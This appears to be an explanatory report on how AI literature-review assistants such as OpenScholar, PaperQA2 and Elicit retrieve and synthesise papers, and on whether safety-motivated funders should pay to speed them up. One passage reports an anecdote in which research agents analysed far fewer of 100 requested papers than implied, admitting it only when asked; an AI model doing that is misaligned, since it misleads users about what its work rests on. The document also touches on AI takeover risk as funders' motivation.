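# Do AI literature-review assistants still need philanthropic or safety-motivated acceleration?

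## What are AI literature-review assistants, and how do they work?

An AI literature-review assistant is software that uses a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) to find, summarise and combine research papers in answer to a question. Someone can type in "does creatine improve memory in older adults?" and a few minutes later get some pages of prose, or a table of studies, with references attached to the claims. These tools are appealing because there is so much research to search through. PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, holds over 36 million articles and gains more than a million a year, according to *Beyond text*, a paper on the use of figures in biomedical search.

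Specialist companies sell these assistants, and the large AI developers have built similar functions into their chatbots. Some philanthropic funders also want to speed up development of the tools because they hope AI can improve human judgement, especially about the risks of AI itself. Whether their money would still add anything to what the companies would do anyway depends partly on which faults remain and which parts of the tools cause them.

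The hardest job people give these tools is the systematic review, which follows a protocol fixed in advance to find, screen, appraise and combine all studies on a question. The protocol names the databases to search, the search terms and the rules for inclusion ("randomised trials, participants over 65"). Reviewers apply those rules to every record the search returns, extract the same information from every study that qualifies, judge how reliable each study is, and often pool the results statistically. An ordinary literature review has none of these requirements; the reviewer reads what seems important and writes it up. Finding all the studies matters because if a review misses a third of the trials, and those are the ones that found no effect, its conclusion can be wrong even if it reports the other trials accurately.

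### Three kinds of tool

Elicit and Consensus are specialist assistants that search an index of scholarly papers and use a language model to work on the results. Elicit says its index holds 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials. Such an index excludes most of the web's low-quality material, but the assistant can't find work that the index lacks. LSE's *Literature Review*, a guidance page for researchers at the London School of Economics that partly dates from 2024, warns that Elicit cannot reach work behind a paywall, including many books. It recommends the tool for exploratory reviews but not for systematic ones.

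Deep-research agents, such as those inside ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are general AI systems that search the web over many steps and write a long report with citations. Their developers publish little about the internals, but open-source versions give a fair idea of how they work. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three of these, including MS-Agent and Nvidia's AI-Q, which held the top two places on a leaderboard of open-source systems in May 2026. Both split the work among several language-model agents. A "searcher" condenses the pages that a web search returns, a "researcher" turns the condensed text into notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" assembles the notes into a report. AI-Q also has a planner, which drafts the outline. The text gets shorter each time one agent passes it to another, and facts or their references can be lost. In the paper's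 tests, only the steps that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes.

Research groups have also built systems and published how they work. The two that matter most here are OpenScholar, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and PaperQA2, from FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. OpenScholar is fully open, including its index and trained models. PaperQA2's public code leaves out the search over full texts held elsewhere and the tool that follows citations from paper to paper.

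These categories are starting to overlap. The research agent that Elicit launched in August 2026 also draws on public data sources and documents customers upload, and since July other companies' agents have been able to call Elicit's search in their own work.

### From a question to a cited report

Nearly all of these tools rest on retrieval-augmented generation, which means having a language model write from documents fetched for the question, and not from memory alone. A model without retrieval composes a reference the way it composes any other sentence, as a plausible string of words, and the result is often a fabricated citation, a reference to a source that does not exist. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, write the alternative as a formula:

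y, C = G(x, R(x, D))

Here x is the question, D is the store of papers, and R is the retriever, which picks passages from D. G is the language model, which takes the question and the passages and produces an answer y with citations C. Every other part of the pipeline extends R or G.

**The index** is built first, before anyone asks a question. OpenScholar's covers 45 million open-access papers. Its developers split each paper into 250-word blocks and put the paper's title at the start of each block, producing 234 million passages.

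**The query** usually needs rewriting because scholarly search engines work poorly with long questions in plain English. A language model first turns the question into keywords. OpenScholar sends these to Semantic Scholar, Ai2's search engine for papers, and keeps the ten most-cited results for each keyword. It also runs the original question through a web search limited to academic sites.

**Embedding search** finds passages by their meaning. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. OpenScholar computes the embeddings for all its passages in advance. When a question arrives, it computes the question's embedding and retrieves the 100 passages with the nearest embeddings. A question about AI systems that hide their abilities during tests could therefore turn up a passage that only uses the term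 "sandbagging", which a keyword search would miss.

Because the question and passage go through the network separately, the comparison is crude. **Reranking** partly corrects this with a second, larger network that takes the question together with one candidate passage and computes a relevance score for the pair. Doing this 234 million times would take too much computation, but it is practical for the few hundred or thousand candidates that are left. OpenScholar then allows at most three passages from any one paper and raises the scores of papers with many citations. Citation counts are a sensible rough guide to quality, though using them presumably works against recent papers and small fields.

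**Screening** determines which papers are included. For a quick answer, the assistant uses only the reranker's top ten passages. A systematic review needs an explicit decision on each paper. One current example is the literature module of *Medea*, an AI agent for drug discovery, which searches two paper databases in parallel, removes duplicates by title and identifier, and has a language model score every remaining paper for topic and type of study. It then sends the papers that pass to OpenScholar for the write-up.

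**Data extraction** fills in a table with a row for each paper and a column for each fact, such as sample size, dose or outcome. Elicit advertises that it can extract up to 20,000 data points from up to 1,000 papers at once, or 20 per paper at both maximums.

In **synthesis**, the language model writes from the selected material. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes PaperQA2, which adds a step before this. A language model summarises each passage with the question in view and scores its relevance, so that only the best summaries reach the writing stage. This step raised accuracy significantly with a strong model, but with weaker ones (GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 3 70B) accuracy was lower than without it.

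**Attaching citations** is mostly bookkeeping, since each passage has a number, which the model writes after any sentence that uses the passage. The resulting link proves that the source exists, but it doesn't prove citation support, meaning that the source says what the sentence claims.

The last step is **self-checking**, in which the system prompts the model to review its own draft for gaps and unsupported claims. This helps, but often the same model that misread a passage while drafting is also checking the draft, so it can miss the error.

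### Recall, precision and compounding loss

Two measures describe how well a search has gone:

recall = relevant papers found ÷ all relevant papers that exist

precision = relevant papers found ÷ all papers found

Recall, which medicine calls "sensitivity", trades off against precision. A search that returned the entire index would have the best recall that index allows but nearly useless precision. People who do systematic reviews strongly favour recall, because an irrelevant paper takes a minute to screen, whereas they never see a paper the search missed. Nobody knows how many relevant papers exist, so testers have to measure recall against an existing list, typically the studies that an earlier human review included.

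Some papers use "recall" and "precision" differently. Hirsch and colleagues use "citation recall" for the share of claims supported by their cited sources, which does not measure how many papers the search missed. Skarlinski and colleagues use "precision" for the share of correct answers among the questions that PaperQA2 did not decline to answer.

Losses multiply along the pipeline. Take an invented but not outlandish case, in which 100 relevant papers exist on some question. The index holds 80 of them. The search finds 70% of those 80, which is 56. Screening correctly keeps 95% of the 56. So the number that reaches the report is

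100 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 53

The report rests on about half of the evidence, even though no single stage looks terrible and the vendor could truthfully advertise 95% recall in screening. Perfect screening would add three papers to the 53, while a complete index would add 13 and a perfect search would add 23. Users would therefore hardly notice if money went into improving screening, which is the easiest stage to measure and already works well.

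For tools that write short answers, the biggest cut in the number of papers may come even later. OpenScholar starts its multi-paper answers from ten passages, so a first draft can draw on at most ten papers, even if the search found hundreds. PaperQA2 used an average of 14.5 papers per question. That is plenty for answering a question, but far too few for a review of everything known about it.

### OpenScholar in detail

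OpenScholar is worth following closely because so much of it is open to inspection. Ai2's *Now in Nature* announced its publication in *Nature* in February 2026, under the title "Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models". A preprint had appeared in November 2024. Its experiments used a version of the corpus that ended in January 2023, so newer papers could enter an answer only through Semantic Scholar or the web search.

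Unlike plain retrieval-augmented generation, the system repeatedly criticizes and revises its answer. The model first drafts an answer from the question and the selected passages. It then writes up to three sentences of criticism, for instance that the draft covers experiments on only one type of task and should include others. If a criticism points to missing content, the model also writes a new search query, and the system adds the results to the pool of passages. The model revises the draft once for each criticism. In a final pass, it checks that every claim that needs a source has one. Where a reference is missing, it looks for a passage that supports the sentence it has already written and inserts the citation.

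The revision loop doesn't always improve the text. Asai and colleagues also ran it with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to generate training data for an 8-billion-parameter model. When they used the larger model to compare first drafts with final versions, it rated the first draft higher about 20% of the time, because repeated revision had made the text redundant or over-edited.

To test this, they built ScholarQABench, whose new part consists of 2,967 expert-written questions. For 2,759 of them, in biomedicine and neuroscience, the experts wrote no answers, so only the citations can be graded. Another 108, in computer science, physics and biomedicine, come with full answers by doctoral students and postdocs, who spent an average of 56 minutes on each. The remaining 100, in computer science, have a marking scheme that lists an average of 4.4 ingredients of a good answer per question. Those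 ingredients make up 60% of the correctness score, and general qualities such as length, expertise and use of citations make up the other 40%. A version of GPT-4o did the marking.

Citation F1 is the harmonic mean, on a scale from 0 to 100, of the share of claims with adequate support and the share of citations that support their claim and are needed there. The results on those 100 questions were as follows.

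| System | Correctness | Citation F1 | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no retrieval | 45.0 | 0.1 | $0.006 |
| Perplexity Pro | 40.0 | not measured | $0.002 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 | $0.30–2.30 |
| OpenScholar, 8B model | 51.1 | 47.9 | $0.003 |
| OpenScholar, Llama 70B | 52.5 | 45.9 | $0.01 |
| OpenScholar, GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 | $0.05 |

The 8B version of OpenScholar, a small open model with good retrieval, beat a much larger model without retrieval by 6.1 points and PaperQA2 by 5.5. (The preprint's abstract gives these margins as 5% and 7%, which doesn't match its own results; the journal's Japanese press summary, Nature Asia's *コンピューターサイエンス:人工知能を活用した科学文献のレビューの改善*, gives 6.1% and 5.5%.) OpenScholar and PaperQA2 did equally well on citations, but PaperQA2 cost at least a hundred times as much. OpenScholar 8B cited no nonexistent papers, whereas 78% to 98% of the papers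 cited by models without retrieval did not exist.

The reranker mattered more than the self-criticism. Removing the reranker lowered the 8B model's citation F1 from 47.9 to 28.2, while removing the self-criticism raised it slightly, to 50.2. Self-criticism did help when GPT-4o was the writer, and removing it lowered correctness by 2.6 points and citation F1 by 8.5. Giving the model more passages did not make up for poor selection. An ordinary Llama 8B got worse when given more than ten passages, while the specially trained version maintained its performance up to about 20.

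Sixteen experts then compared machine answers with the 108 human ones. They preferred OpenScholar's answer 51% of the time with the 8B model and 70% with GPT-4o, compared with 32% for GPT-4o alone. Coverage was the main reason they gave. The machine answers were at least twice as long as the human ones, which could have swayed the experts, so the team shortened 50 of them to roughly human length. Experts still preferred the shortened answers or declared a tie in 75% of cases. The recurring complaint was that some of the cited papers were outdated or less relevant than the field's representative work.

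The comparison by Asai and colleagues makes a good case that retrieval and reranking work better than relying on a model's memory, and that openly available parts are enough to build a useful assistant. It is weak evidence about the market in late 2026, because every system tested dates from 2024 and none was a deep-research agent from a large developer. PaperQA2 was also at a disadvantage, since Asai and colleagues had no access to paywalled papers and instead gave it the open ones that their own pipeline and Semantic Scholar suggested. They caution that systems of this kind cannot fully automate literature synthesis, and Nature Asia's press release repeats the point. Ai2 has since incorporated the work into Asta, its research assistant, and DR Tulu, a model that searches over several steps.

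### Fixed workflows and free agents

OpenScholar runs the same stages in the same order for every question. PaperQA2 instead uses an agent, a language model that chooses each step based on what it has found so far. The agent has separate tools for searching papers, gathering evidence, following citations forwards and backwards, and writing an answer, and it can call them in any order and any number of times.

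There is decent evidence that this freedom helps. Skarlinski and colleagues tested PaperQA2 on LitQA2, 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers each appear in the body of one obscure recent paper but not in its abstract. The agent correctly answered 66.0% of all questions and 85.2% of those it chose to answer. Biologists with a week, internet access and cash incentives scored 67.7% and 73.8% respectively. When the team replaced the agent with a hard-coded sequence of search, evidence and answer, accuracy dropped significantly. They attributed the difference to recall, because the agent could try other keywords when a search found too little, though it averaged only 1.26 searches per question.

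When the job is to treat thousands of papers alike rather than to find one, though, free agents characteristically skip some of them. Elicit's founders, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, described this failure in 2026 in *Radically Better Reasoning*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Stuhlmüller had asked several research agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicology of a type of cancer drug. When he asked how many papers they had really analysed, they conceded that they had not done all 100. This is an anecdote from a competitor, with no count of how often it happened, but his explanation is plausible. A report based on 30 papers can read just like one based on 100, so if training rewards the quality of the finished report and the grader never checks the steps behind it, the model isn't rewarded for opening the other 70. Stuhlmüller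 believes that the large developers do mostly grade final output, but he said this was speculation.

The output alone cannot settle some questions, even in principle. If a user asks whether any paper refutes a claim and the assistant says no, it has no paper to cite. The only evidence for that answer is that the search would have found such a paper if one existed, and the user cannot know that without knowing what the search did.

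Some years ago, Elicit started with a fixed sequence of search, summary, screening, extraction and writing, which was dependable but suited only one kind of question. During 2025 the company rebuilt the product around a compromise. An agent still interprets the request and decides what to do, but it does so by writing a short program in a small language that Elicit designed for the purpose. The language's commands are units of reasoning, such as "screen these papers by these criteria" or "extract these facts". For example, a program might apply three inclusion rules to every paper the search returned, then record the dose, sample size and outcome for each paper that passes. Ordinary software then runs the program, and a loop over 10,000 papers makes 10,000 calls to a language model. Byun said that paper number 5 and paper number 9,999 go through the same process. Because each call is a small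 task, cheaper models can handle many of them while a stronger model does the planning.

The guarantee covers only execution. Each call is still a language model's judgement about one paper and can be wrong, and a badly worded inclusion rule will now cause consistent errors across the whole list. In the invented example, the design protects the 95% at the screening stage but does little for the 80% in the index or the 70% in the search. Elicit makes a similar distinction, saying its product can automate screening and data extraction for systematic reviews while only "partially supporting" search and report writing.

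Byun also told The Cognitive Revolution that no other model could guarantee the same uniform treatment. But Stuhlmüller thought the model companies were moving somewhat in the same direction, and mentioned that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had recently launched a workflows feature with similar properties.

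## When is it worth paying to speed up a tool that companies are already building?

Suppose a foundation had paid a team to build something like Elicit's uniform treatment of every paper, and a large AI developer would have released the same feature three months after the team finished. The foundation would have bought three months, however good the team's work was and however long it took. This quantity is the counterfactual acceleration, meaning how much earlier a capability arrives because of a given effort than it would have without it:

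counterfactual acceleration = arrival date without the effort − arrival date with the effort

Few people would donate money to get a software feature three months sooner. Those who would do so for AI literature-review tools expect AI to become dangerous fairly soon, and they think a few months might determine whether the people in charge understand the dangers in time.

### Why anyone wants these tools early

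Lukas Finnveden makes a strong version of this case in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI. "Epistemics" here means how people find out what is true. Finnveden believes that most of the risk of AI systems taking over comes from "unforced errors", because hardly anyone powerful wants a takeover but he thinks many powerful people underestimate the danger. His probability of a takeover would fall by more than half if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it.

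That is one person's judgement, without a model behind it. It is also an estimate of what accurate beliefs would achieve. A research tool would achieve less, because a minister or the board of an AI company would have to ask it a question, believe the answer and act on it, possibly against their own interests.

Paying to make AI better at this kind of analysis sooner may be worthwhile even if it will improve anyway, because advice on handling a dangerous capability is worth much less if it comes six months after the capability does. In *Project ideas*, a post from January 2024, Finnveden conceded that AI's potential to help later is one of the best reasons not to work yet on questions such as how countries could coordinate during a very rapid burst of AI progress. But he saw no guarantee that AI would be able to analyse such problems before it was able to cause them.

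Changing that order on purpose is an example of differential technological development, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* describes it as his alternative to slowing technology as a whole. The idea covered tools for thinking from early on. In a 2002 paper quoted by another overview page, *Differential technological development*, Bostrom recommended vigorous work on technologies that "make us smarter individually and collectively". His list also included surveillance.

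Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, use low-emission technology as their precedent, since developing it sooner can limit climate change. They say the approach is useful in practice only if people can anticipate what a technology will do and change when it arrives relative to others. They find that both are sometimes possible, and they offer the approach as one lens among several (the 2024 journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, renames it). Both conditions are harder to meet for literature-review assistants. Their effects are harder to anticipate because AI developers can use them too, and their timing is harder to change because companies already have reasons to build them.

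Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt apply the idea to AI products in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). "Existential security" means safety from catastrophes that would end humanity or permanently ruin its future. They focus on speeding up helpful applications because a small group can do that alone, whereas slowing something down usually requires consensus. They argue that when AI is improving quickly, even a small speed-up could put a protective capability ahead of the dangerous one it is meant to counter. They suggest that around 30% of people working on existential risk should make such applications a focus. Literature review isn't among their examples of promising applications, but fact-checking and automated safety research are, and both depend on finding and reading papers.

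### What companies would do anyway

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt estimate that applications that are obviously valuable or in fashion may be sped up by only weeks or a few months. Those that are hard to envision, offer weak commercial rewards or face some other obstacle may be sped up by many months or even years. They don't expect to bring any important application forward by decades. Literature-review assistants as a whole look closer to the fashionable end, since specialist companies and large developers already compete to offer them. But some features may still have little commercial appeal. For example, a drug company will pay for better extraction from clinical trials but has no obvious reason to pay for an index of forum posts about AI alignment.

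In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), the same authors give three reasons why outside money might achieve less than it appears to:

- Companies may already have taken the best opportunities, leaving little to speed up.
- Companies may respond to the money by doing less themselves. If a foundation pays for a free screening tool, a firm that had planned one can move its engineers to something else. This is displacement, and unless the funder keeps paying, the technology drifts back to the path it would have followed anyway.
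- Automation may make the work cheap to copy. A piece of software that takes a team a year to write today might take an AI coding agent an afternoon in two years' time.

They don't think any of these objections is fatal. The market might take a year or two to adjust, and even a temporary gain could matter if it comes at a crucial moment. An early gain might also compound by helping the application improve faster afterwards. Funders can look for applications that the market rewards poorly, and for work that AI will be slow to automate because it needs human input or biological experiments. They can also use the market, by showing that an application is valuable to attract other people's money.

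Some of these replies are much stronger than others for literature-review assistants. Demonstrating value does little for a product that already has paying customers, although it might help a feature that no company has tried. The reply about timing depends on when the funder expects the crucial moment. Paying for a few months' lead is reasonable if the funder thinks that moment has already begun, but the lead will have vanished by then if it is some way off. The advice to look for poorly rewarded applications is the strongest, because it applies whenever the crucial moment comes.

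Funding can also be wasted when the underlying technology changes. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give the example of automated translation, where deep learning made the previous generation of tools obsolete. They suggest aiming for gains in the near future, which is easier to predict, or for things that would be useful under many technical approaches, such as high-quality datasets. They consider it riskier to fund scaffolding for a particular model, meaning the prompts, tools and fixed steps that developers build around it.

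### What lasts

Finnveden says it is straightforward to improve AI's epistemic abilities in the short run, but he expects that much of this work won't matter after a couple of years. He describes two main ways a project can become irrelevant.

One is the "bitter lesson", the observation in AI research that methods that use more computation tend to overtake methods built around human knowledge. A funder should therefore avoid problems that more computing power will solve by default. The other is that someone with more resources does the same thing better. AI companies have huge incentives to build agents that can work for longer and use ordinary software, and those abilities will also improve research tools, so a small funder has little reason to work on them. His guideline is to "avoid building stuff that others will build better".

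The short history of literature tools partly supports him. Elicit replaced its original fixed sequence of steps in 2025, so the work that went into that sequence didn't stay useful for long. But scaffolding doesn't always lose its value as models improve. PaperQA2's passage summaries helped a strong model but not weaker ones. That comparison covers only a few models from around 2024, so it doesn't show that the summaries are still useful now.

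Finnveden's preference for durable work and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's suggestion of near-term gains are close in practice. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would pay for scaffolding that the next generation of models will make obsolete only if the boost falls in a critical period or has compounding benefits. Finnveden accepts that temporary gains have some value, because the people who produce them learn skills they can use on later models, and because an early demonstration can persuade AI companies and governments to invest. Most of the remaining disagreement is about when the important decisions will be made, since a tool that lasts a year is good enough if those decisions are a year away.

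Early gains might also persist by themselves. Forethought's *AI for epistemics: The good, the bad and the ugly* proposes that better reasoning tools help people recognise and choose good tools in future, while bad tools have the opposite effect. The order in which people build and adopt tools would then have lasting consequences. The essay supports this with broad historical cases, such as the Scientific Revolution for the good effect and cults for the bad one, and acknowledges forces that counteract both. It's hard to draw a conclusion about literature search in particular from this evidence.

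### Is literature review ambitious enough?

One of the projects Finnveden favours in his essay is "ambitious epistemic assistance", meaning AI that does a large amount of intellectual work and could scale up to be extremely valuable. It might, for instance, help with policy analysis or with working out how an AI system might cause harm. His example of something insufficiently ambitious is a tool that automates literature reviews with a rigid structure, such as one that finds randomised medical trials and pools their results. He objects that a tool could do such a narrow job perfectly and still not speed up the larger effort by much.

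Some arithmetic shows why that could be true. Let f be the share of a researcher's time that goes on reading, and let a tool make the reading s times faster. Then

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a researcher spends 20% of her time reading, so a 100-day project contains 20 days of reading and 80 days of other work. If a tool halves the reading time, the project takes 90 days, which makes her 1.11 times as fast. If the tool makes reading instantaneous, the project still takes 80 days, so no reading tool can make her more than 1.25 times as fast. If she needs five days to check the output of the tool that halves her reading time, the project takes 95 days and the speed-up falls to about 1.05.

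The 20% figure is invented, and the ceiling depends heavily on it. For an analyst who spends 70% of the time reading, halving the reading time makes the whole job 1.54 times as fast, and the ceiling is 3.3 times. So part of the disagreement over whether literature tools matter is about f, the share of time spent reading.

A commenter on Forethought's essay about the good, the bad and the ugly would put f very high for society as a whole, because almost everything people know beyond what they have sensed themselves has reached them through many rounds of retelling and summary. The commenter sees most of the direct work of collective reasoning as checking and "secondary research": tracing where a claim came from, finding the evidence behind it, gathering the best arguments on each side and finding reasons to discount some testimony. AI would help mainly by making this clerical work abundant,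 and less by producing insights of its own.

If that is right, literature-review assistants do much of what Finnveden wants from AI. But the two positions don't fully conflict, because they concern different tasks. Finnveden's example is a tool that pools medical trials, which come in a standard format and answer a narrow question. The commenter has in mind open-ended checking across all kinds of sources, including political ones, and an assistant that could do that well would probably count as ambitious by Finnveden's standard. The commenter also suspected that most of the overall task is getting people to want accurate beliefs, which a better search engine does little to achieve.

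The arithmetic measures only speed. A review that turns up a failed experiment from six years ago can save a team from repeating it, which may be worth more than all the hours they would have spent reading. For a funder who cares about decisions, correcting one mistaken belief before someone acts on it could matter more than saving time. These benefits depend on the tool finding and weighing the right studies, not just getting through the usual ones faster.

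### Where the bottleneck is

How long the work lasts also depends on what is holding the tools back, because money spent on anything else is mostly wasted. In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026), Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt say that the main obstacle has changed and will change again. Two years earlier, it was the quality of the underlying models. By the time they wrote, they thought many useful tools could work with existing models and the larger obstacle was that nobody had put in the development effort.

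OpenScholar's results fit that account, since a small model with a carefully built system around it did better than a much stronger model working from memory. But companies are already developing literature-review assistants, unlike the neglected tools that Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt have in mind.

They expect AI systems to do more and more of the research and engineering themselves, so that an organisation with a large computing budget could turn it directly into better tools. Other inputs would then run short:

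- Compute, which favours AI companies, governments and the largest philanthropic funders.
- Adoption and trust, since a very good tool achieves nothing if the right people don't use it.
- Ground truth, meaning some independent way to tell whether an answer is good. Forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong, but there is no equivalent for many conceptual questions.

One commenter on *AI for epistemics* reported having the last problem as a user. The commenter could not trust an AI to judge whether the conclusions of a paper from an unfamiliar field were reasonable, and had seen hardly any improvement in this while AI improved greatly at mathematics and coding.

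If Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt are right about this sequence, there is more reason for the earlier worry that automation will make today's work cheap to copy. Funding for ordinary software engineering would stay useful for the shortest time. Work that runs at human speed, such as recording experts' judgements for later use in training or testing a system, would keep its value longer, because extra AI labour may not speed it up much.

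They point out that waiting until everything is cheap to build is also risky. If progress is fast, the order in which capabilities arrive may matter a great deal, and a tool that becomes trivially cheap to build a few months after a crucial decision is too late to help with it. So expecting AI to automate development soon is a reason to spend less on what automation will deliver in time, and more on what it will deliver late or not at all.

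### Crowded and neglected fields

A field is crowded if it already receives so much money and talent that a little more changes little, and the opposite of crowded is neglected. A simple model puts numbers on the difference. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Part 4: The law of logarithmic returns*, argued that when a field consists of many dissimilar, one-off problems, its total benefits should grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources it has received:

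B = k × ln(R) + c

Here B is the benefit, R is the resources, and k and c are constants for the field. Each doubling of the money buys the same amount of progress, so going from $1 million to $2 million is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. He cited data on drug approvals and the historical progress of research, among other things, in support. If a field has R and a funder adds a grant g, the gain is

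k × ln(1 + g/R)

In a hypothetical field with $200 million in existing spending, a $2 million grant yields k ln(1.01), or about 0.01k. In one with $1 million, the same grant yields k ln(3), or about 1.1k. The grant does roughly 110 times as much good in the smaller field, provided that k is the same in both.

Displacement then has to come off. Say that companies in the large field cut their own spending by $1.6 million in response to the grant, or would have paid for that much of the work anyway. Only $0.4 million is then additional, and the gain falls to ln(1.002), about 0.002. In the small field there is less to displace. Even if every existing funder left, the grant would replace their $1 million and add another $1 million, which gives ln(2), or about 0.69. The advantage of the small field has grown from about 110 times to about 350 times. (It would shrink again if large new funders were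 about to enter the small field, since the grant could displace their money too.)

These ratios look decisive, but they rest on assumptions that often fail.

The constant k is the most important of them. A field can be small because its problems are unimportant or intractable, and then a low k cancels out the advantage of being neglected. In the example, before accounting for displacement, the large field would need a k about 110 times higher to match the small one. A ratio that large is not absurd if one field affects billions of people and the other a few hundred researchers. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?*, a post on the EA Forum, argues more generally that diminishing returns within each field do not guarantee that extra money does more in neglected fields, and that diminishing returns may be less common than people assume.

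The logarithm is also unreliable for fields with almost no funding. A field with $1,000 would gain ln(2,001), about 7.6, from the same grant, or seven times as much as the field with $1 million. But a field that empty may have nobody to hire and no users to consult, so the first money could achieve very little. Some projects also need a minimum sum. If a licence to index a publisher's papers costs $10 million, a $2 million contribution buys nothing until someone supplies the rest.

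It is also hard to decide where the field of literature-review assistants begins and ends. The model assumes one-off problems, but literature tools for different subjects share most of their parts. A better reranker built for medicine may work nearly as well for computer science. One could describe "literature review for AI alignment" as a field with $1 million or as a corner of a field with $200 million, and this choice would change the estimated value of a grant a hundredfold. Classifying each part of a tool separately avoids this problem. Parts that general tools will improve anyway belong to the crowded field, even when alignment researchers use them, so only the remaining parts count as neglected.

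### The same tools can speed up AI development

People who want more time to prepare for powerful AI have a reason to be wary of funding any improvement to AI tools. Researchers at AI companies also read papers, so a better literature-review assistant could help them build more capable systems sooner. The dangers that the assistant was meant to help people understand would then arrive sooner too.

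In Forethought's appendices, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt say the answer depends on how close an application is to AI research itself. Automated negotiation tools, for example, are peripheral. They could speed up AI progress by adding to hype and investment, or slow it by drawing talented people away from other AI work, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think the net effect is likely very small. But automating research in one area may help automate it in others, and they accept that the effect may then be significant. In those cases, the funder has to weigh the benefit of having the application earlier against the benefit of delaying AI progress by leaving the application alone. They add that even someone who strongly wants to avoid faster AI progress should find some applications worth speeding up.

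This framing is sensible, but it doesn't settle the comparison. Literature-review assistants are closer to research automation than to negotiation. In the comments on *AI for AI for Epistemics*, one reader passed on a concern from Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, that generally improving AI's epistemics will also improve its capabilities, perhaps by just as much. Good research consists largely of working out what the problem is, what people already know about it and what follows. The commenter doubted the trade-off had to be as bad as one to one, but gave no estimate.

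Finnveden's distinction between understanding and building gives some reason to agree with the commenter. "Building" includes coding, AI research and biotechnology, where experiments give quick feedback and the work divides into specialised pieces. Forecasting, policy and strategy count as "understanding", which requires combining a lot of messy information from different disciplines. He suspects, without being confident, that it would be good for AI to be relatively better at understanding. Reading is plausibly a larger share of understanding work than of building work. If an AI engineer spent 5% of the time reading and a policy analyst 50%, a tool that cut reading time to zero would make the engineer at most 1.05 times as fast and the analyst up to twice as fast. Those shares are invented too, and the calculation leaves out AI agents that do research themselves and can call a literature-search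 tool as often as they like.

The specific project funded probably matters more than the general category of tool. If a new retrieval method worked on any subject, AI companies would quickly add it to their own research tools. A well-organised index of AI safety research would help them much less with building stronger models, although some of that research does help.

Displacement also limits the harm from speeding up AI. If companies would have released the same general-purpose improvement a month later, a grant for it adds at most one month of that improvement's help to AI progress, and the benefit is just as small. When many companies are already doing the work, the funder will most likely lose only the money. Speeding up AI becomes a serious concern when a funder pays for a general-purpose improvement that would not otherwise have existed.

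*Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* gives a more speculative reason to pay for acceleration. AI advisers that reason well might recognise that uncontrolled AI self-improvement is dangerous and advise people to stop it. The advisers would need to do much more than review literature, and people would need to listen to them.

### A four-part test

A funder can apply these arguments to a proposal by asking four questions. Scores on the first three effectively multiply together, so a proposal that scores close to zero on any one of them is not worth funding, however well it does on the others. The fourth is about a downside to subtract from the result.

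- **Importance.** If the tool worked, which decisions or research would go differently? The answer should name the users, and if the claim is about speed, it should say how much of their time the tool could save.
- **Displacement.** How much of the work would someone else have paid for, and how soon? What counts is the time between the date the funder can achieve and the date on which a company would have delivered something about as good.
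- **Persistence.** Will the gain still exist when people need it, or will a newer model or a richer competitor have replaced it? A short-lived gain can pass if the decisions it should inform are close.
- **Side effects.** Who else will the tool make faster, and at what? General methods need more scrutiny here than data or indexes that serve one community.

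## Who builds these tools, and who pays for them?

The easiest way to answer the displacement question in that test is to look at who already builds literature-review assistants and where their money comes from. There are many builders, with quite different sources of income.

| Builder | Examples | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist companies | Elicit, Consensus, SciSpace, Undermind, Scite | Subscribers and investors |
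| Medical search companies | OpenEvidence | Advertisers and investors (free to doctors) |
| General AI companies | Deep-research agents in ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity | Subscribers and investors |
| Publishers and indexers | Elsevier's Scopus AI, Clarivate's Web of Science Research Assistant | University libraries |
| Search engines | Google Scholar | Google (free to users) |
| Non-profits | Ai2, FutureHouse | Philanthropists |

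Nearly all of these tools offer much the same basic service. For the general AI companies, it is almost a by-product of wanting agents that can research anything, from tax law to holiday flights, because an agent that does this well will also be passable at scientific papers. Elsevier's advantage is that it already holds the full text of its own journals, which rivals have to license or do without.

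The companies also compete on quality. In July 2026, Elicit published a comparison of its paper search with five other systems on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and reported that its own search retrieved more of the relevant papers. Because Elicit was testing its own product, the result is weak evidence about which search is best, but it is better evidence that companies can advertise finding more papers and so have a reason to improve their search without a grant.

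Some public and charitable money goes to evidence synthesis, the wider work of combining studies to inform medicine and policy. Wellcome, a British health charity, and UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, have both backed such work, including AI tools. Their funding makes the general problem less neglected, but their priorities are mostly health and public policy, so a funder worried about AI risk shouldn't count on them to cover that subject.

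### How alignment money became a research assistant

Elicit is the clearest case of philanthropic money coming before commercial money. It began inside Ought, a non-profit that Andreas Stuhlmüller founded after working as a researcher at Stanford. In May 2018, Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, awarded Ought $525,000.

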